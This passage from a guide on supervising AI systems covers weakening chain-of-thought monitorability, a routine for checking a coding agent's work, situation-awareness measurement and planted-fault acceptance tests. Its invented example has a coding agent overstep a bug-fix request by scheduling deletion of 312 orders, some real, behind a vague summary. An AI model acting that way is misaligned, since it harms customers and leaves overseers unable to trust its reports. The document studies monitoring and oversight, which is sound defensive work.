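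Reading the agent's written reasoning is not a substitute, and that reasoning is becoming less reliable as a record of what the agent did. Runtime monitors commonly read a model's actions, its reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked how well such monitoring can work, on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

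One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

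OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, improved models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor.

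A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning on a long task, and the text can help an operator find where a misunderstanding began. But operators can no longer assume that the text includes every decision a coding agent made, even if the agent is not hiding anything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says oversight includes being able to work out afterwards what happened in an incident. To do this, an organization needs logs of every command, its result and the account it ran under, stored where the agent cannot edit them.

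A log of actions can show that an agent deleted 312 records, but not whether anybody wanted them deleted. To judge that, the operator has to compare the log with the request.

### Returning to a coding agent after two hours

An operator can combine these findings into a routine for returning to an agent's work: pause the agent safely, list what changed, restate the goal, identify the agent's assumptions, ask what it will do next, and verify one consequential item independently. Some evidence supports parts of this routine, but nobody has tested the whole. An invented case illustrates it.

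Customers of an online shop have been getting two confirmation emails for some orders. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this and leaves for two hours. When the developer returns, the agent is still working and has posted a summary: "Duplicate confirmations fixed. Cleanup of duplicate orders prepared. Running final tests."

The developer begins by pausing the agent so the situation does not change while they try to understand it. The pause should take effect after the current operation, because stopping halfway through a change to the database could leave it inconsistent. If the agent is doing damage, the developer should stop it immediately and deal with the inconsistency later. Pausing the agent may not pause the programs it has started, so the developer also looks for anything still running or scheduled to run.

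The next step is to list what changed, using the records of each system and leaving the agent's summary aside for now.

| Where the developer looks | What has changed since they left |
|---|---|
| Version history of the code | 14 edited files, 11 of them tests |
| Database log | A new table that lists 312 orders |
| Mail server | 3 test emails to the developer's own address |
| Scheduled jobs | A new job that will delete the listed orders at 2 a.m. |
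| Accounts and permissions | Nothing |

The version history alone would have shown only a small code change. The deletion appears only in the list of scheduled jobs, and it would have gone ahead even with the agent paused. The developer switches the job off first. A team that uses agents regularly should write a small program to gather this list automatically, because people will skip a step that requires opening five tools.

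Now the developer rereads the original request and restates the goal in one sentence: "Each order should produce one confirmation email." It is better to do this before studying the agent's explanation, which could make the deletion seem like a natural part of the job. The request did not include removing orders. The agent may have had a good reason, but it has gone from fixing an email problem to making a decision about the shop's sales records.

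To find the agent's assumptions, the developer asks which choices it made that the request did not settle, and what it looked for but could not find. The agent answers that it treated two orders as duplicates if the same customer had spent the same amount within ten minutes, because the database has no field that marks a duplicate. The developer should also look for assumptions in the list of changes, since an agent may not report one it does not recognize as an assumption. In Microsoft's third study, two participants reasonably became suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty.

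Before asking the agent what it will do next, the developer predicts that it will finish the tests and switch on the new email code. The agent answers that it will do both, and that it will also send an apology to the customers whose orders it removes. The difference shows the developer what they had not yet understood. A match would have been some evidence that the developer was ready to supervise again. The answer is only a statement of intent, so the developer should also compare it with the agent's first few actions after the pause.

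The last step is to verify one consequential item with evidence that does not come from the agent. Here that item is whether the 312 orders really are duplicates. Rerunning the 11 tests would be easier, but a wrong deletion would do far more harm. Participants in the Microsoft study often checked easy parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

A random check could easily miss the problem. If 10 of the 312 are real orders, checking one at random would find a mistake about 3 percent of the time, and checking 20 would find at least one about half the time. The developer can do better by checking the cases where the agent's assumption is most likely to be wrong, such as two orders placed nine minutes apart for delivery to different addresses. For this pair, the payment company's records show two separate payments and the warehouse has shipped two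 parcels, because a customer bought the same gift for two people.

The developer deletes the scheduled job, tells the agent not to remove or alter any orders, and withdraws its permission to delete from the live database. The email fix still needs a separate check, since duplicate orders may not have caused the extra emails. The developer finds an order that produced two confirmations last week, places an identical one in a test copy of the shop, and counts the emails that arrive.

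## Testing whether the supervision works

Even well-trained operators with a sensible routine and clear alerts can miss most faults, so the employer has to test whether they detect the faults they are supposed to. Measuring their situation awareness as well can help explain any misses.

### Measuring situation awareness

New systems are often required to maintain or improve situation awareness, but Mantua (2023) points out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that testers have no single standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools and concluded that SAGAT currently has the best claim to be good practice.

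In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screens and asks the operator about the situation. The tester then marks each reply right or wrong using answers from experts with full knowledge of the simulation.

In SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the simulation keeps running and the screens stay visible. The tester asks one question at a time and records how accurately and quickly the operator answers. The operator can postpone a question when busy. An operator who has to search for the answer will take longer than one who already knows it.

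With self-ratings, operators judge their own awareness after the session. The most common form is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide applications for help with rent. Officers review the decisions during the day, and at 5 p.m. the system sends out every decision that nobody has stopped. A SAGAT session could include these questions:

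| Level | Question about one application | Question about the day's work |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What monthly income did the system use for this family? | How many refusals are due to go out today? |
| Understanding | Which payments make up that income, and should they all count? | Why have refusals doubled since this morning? |
| Projection | What will the family receive if you do nothing? | If the tax records stay unavailable, which applications will the system get wrong next? |

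Writing good questions requires a detailed analysis of the job. An officer doesn't need to remember a case number, so asking for it would test memory for trivia. The planner's list of events is a useful starting point, since each event suggests something the operator must know in time.

### How far to trust the scores

*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had expected, such as one between two displays, in 85.5 percent of 152 studies. It did so in 94 percent of the 64 studies that froze the task as intended, had enough participants, and analyzed the answers by question or by level. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64 percent of studies.

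SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any. Because operators can postpone SPAM questions, they may answer mostly in calm moments, when their awareness is best. SAGAT requires freezing the task, which a tester cannot do on a real road or in a hospital ward. Freezing is easier when the task is supervising an AI agent, because the tester can pause a copy of the agent at any step.

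Most studies in Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis found no significant correlation between self-ratings on SART and answers to factual questions. Endsley argues that the ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. This fits the coding study, where participants were about as confident when they missed defects as when they resolved them. People may also rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they were lucky. An employer can use self-ratings to find out where operators feel lost, but not to show that they understand what is happening.

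A good SAGAT score doesn't guarantee good performance either. Endsley reported strong average correlations between awareness and performance, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that the averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they counted all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so differences in awareness accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in performance instead of 21 percent.

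Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its results was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, a single result has a 41 percent chance of being significant. A paper with three independent results would have about a 79 percent chance of full marks, even though most of its results would probably not be significant.

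*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and performance. This is too weak for an employer to approve a post on awareness scores alone. The scores are more useful for finding specific gaps to fix, such as when officers know the income figure but not which payments it includes.

### How many planted faults a test needs

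The direct way to measure detection is to plant known faults and count how many the operators catch. If operators miss a share m of faults, the chance that they catch all of n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below m, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m).

For a miss rate of 5 percent, the formula gives 58.4, so operators must catch all 59 faults in a test of 59. If they missed 5 percent of faults on average, they would do this only 4.8 percent of the time. A test that allows one miss needs more faults.

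| Miss rate the test should rule out | Faults needed if operators catch all of them | Faults needed if they may miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Good operators can fail such a test by bad luck. A team that misses only 1 percent of faults has a 55 percent chance of catching all 59, but a 76 percent chance of passing the longer test, which has 93 faults and allows one miss. If faults are easy to plant, the longer test is fairer. Bad posts usually fail quickly. Operators who caught 39 percent of faults, as participants in the coding study did, would have a 94 percent chance of missing at least one of the first three.

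The formula assumes that each fault is a separate piece of evidence. Six faults given to the same officer are not, because a careful officer may catch all six and a careless one may miss several. A standard correction divides the number of faults by

1 + (k − 1)r,

where k is the number of faults per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. If ten officers each receive six faults and r is 0.2, the 60 faults count as only 30. Catching them all would then rule out a miss rate of about 10 percent, not 5.

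The test also needs normal cases, because an officer who stopped every decision would catch all the planted faults but bring the agency's work to a halt. The pass mark must therefore limit false alarms.

### Each person can be surprised only once

Once operators have encountered a planted failure, they expect another, which is known as the first-failure problem. The pooled simulator studies of pilots suggested that people miss fewer surprising events after the first. If a test gives each operator ten faults, therefore, only the first measures how well they detect a failure they don't expect, because they are already prepared for the other nine.

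Where real failures are rare and the employer plants no faults in daily work, the relevant result is whether each operator catches their first test fault. Showing that operators miss fewer than 5 percent of true surprises therefore takes 59 people, and giving 59 faults to a smaller group is not enough. If a team has only 12 operators and all of them catch their first fault, the test rules out a miss rate of 22 percent or more. A small employer could pool its results with others that use the same system and displays, or accept a weaker conclusion and rely more on automated limits.

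The tests should cover different people, days and times of day. If all the faults appear on Tuesday mornings, the result shows little about a night shift. Spreading the tests over months covers more conditions but gives operators time to warn each other, so a week or two is a reasonable compromise. The employer can also compare the first and last days, since a large improvement may mean that operators have warned each other.

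If an employer plants faults permanently, operators will expect faults in real work just as they did in the test, so the test results are a better guide to their real performance. But a new kind of fault can still surprise them. Whoever runs the test should therefore report results separately for first faults, later faults and new kinds of fault.

### Signs in daily operation

Planted faults are too infrequent to show whether supervision is getting worse from week to week. Everyday records can give earlier hints, but each hint has more than one possible explanation.

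| Sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | Officers have stopped reading | The display is clearer, or the cases are simpler |
| Reviews get longer | Officers are checking more carefully | They leave cases open while doing something else |
| Officers disagree with the system less often | They accept whatever it decides | The system makes fewer errors |
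| Officers ask for more evidence less often | They no longer look for problems | The evidence is now on the first screen |

The rate at which officers disagree with the system is especially easy to misread. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and officers catch 80 percent of the errors, so they correct 4 percent of all decisions. If corrections fall to 1.6 percent, the system's error rate may have dropped to 2 percent while officers still catch 80 percent of the errors. Or the error rate may still be 5 percent, with officers now catching only 32 percent of the errors. To tell which has happened, someone has to review a random sample of the approved decisions from scratch.

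A reviewer who asks for evidence isn't necessarily checking it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Even a reviewer who opens a source may only be confirming that it exists.

Collecting these signs means recording how long each person spends on a case, what they open and how often they object. Employers can limit this surveillance by keeping results for teams instead of individuals and deleting the detailed records after a fixed period. Individual scores are often too unreliable to justify action such as discipline. If each of 140 officers catches 90 percent of faults and receives ten planted faults a year, about ten officers will miss three or more by chance, even though they are as skilled as the rest.

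### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
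- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state.

The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not set a minimum hit rate or prescribe a test.

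Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union postponed it in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the late preparation of standards among the difficulties that made changes necessary. According to the law firm Steptoe, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in Section 2. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

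No harmonized standard yet describes how an organization can prove that its oversight works. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption that a system complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

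In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. A checklist could confirm that oversight officers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. This is easy, but officers could satisfy every item and still miss most errors. An auditor could instead observe whether officers detect and correct errors, but this takes time and expertise and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when a checklist gives no clear answer.

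A checklist cannot clearly show whether operators will detect rare faults, so a test is necessary wherever missing one would cause serious harm. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organization can justify almost any arrangement afterward as the best possible. Setting the pass mark before the test prevents this.

### An acceptance test from start to finish

The benefits agency in the example has 140 officers. It expects its system to make 200,000 decisions a year, about 2,000 of them wrongful refusals. Its appeals team can correct 100 of these a year before the families fall behind on rent, so the officers may miss at most 5 percent of the wrongful refusals. The agency writes down the terms of the test before it starts.

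| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Planted faults | Each officer receives one wrongful refusal. The system has counted a child's disability payment as income, used an old rent figure or confused two people with the same name. |
| Misses | All 59 officers in the test must stop their planted refusal before 5 p.m. |
| False alarms | Officers may stop no more than 25 of 350 correct decisions. |
| Stop control | In a drill, the stop button must hold back all of that day's letters. |
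| Action on failure | Specialists decide every case the system would refuse, working from the documents without seeing its answer, until the post passes. |
| Retest | The agency may retest once, after fixing the cause, with officers who have not yet met a planted fault. |

Staying within the limit of 25 false alarms would show, with the same 95 percent confidence, that officers stop fewer than 10 percent of correct decisions. Acting on a failed test is expensive. If a fifth of all decisions are refusals and each takes a specialist 20 minutes, the agency needs about eight more full-time staff. Managers who had not committed themselves in advance might then be tempted to accept 57 catches out of 59, even though that result is still compatible with a miss rate of 10 percent.

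Officers know that the agency may plant a fault during the year, but not when. The agency picks 59 officers at random and spreads the faults over different hours of one week. The software cannot send a letter about a planted case. Officers are told about the planted fault once they have responded, or at 5 p.m. if they miss it, and are asked not to discuss it that week.

On Monday, 12 officers receive their planted refusal and two let it through. The post has failed, so the agency calls in the specialists and stops the test, leaving 128 officers who have not received a planted fault. The agency had to show that officers miss fewer than 5 percent of faults, and it has not done so. The result does not prove that they miss more than 5 percent, because at exactly that rate, two or more of 12 officers would miss a fault about 12 percent of the time.

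Both officers missed the disability payment. To find out why, the agency runs a SAGAT session with the 12 officers, freezing a simulated day's work four times to question them. The officers give the correct income figure in 45 of 48 answers, but correctly identify the payments it includes in only 14 of 48. The screen shows only the total, so telling officers to concentrate would not help. The agency adds a list of the payments to the screen and a fixed rule that blocks any refusal based on a child's disability payment, so that catching this fault no longer depends on an officer.

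Two months later, the agency tests 59 of the remaining 128 officers with the other two kinds of fault. All 59 stop the planted refusal, and together they wrongly stop 19 of 350 correct decisions. The stop button works, the post passes, and the specialists return to their usual work.

The limit of one retest matters because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A post with a miss rate of 5 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault planted in the test, not to kinds that nobody thought to plant. Ruling out a miss rate of roughly 10 percent for any one kind takes about 30 catches of that kind without a miss.

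The agency now has 71 officers who have met a planted fault and 69 who have not. It can plant faults regularly in the work of the 71 to watch for a decline, and keep the other 69 for a new test after the next major change to the system. Those 69 will miss the practice until then, so the agency should regularly plant faults in their work too once that test is over.
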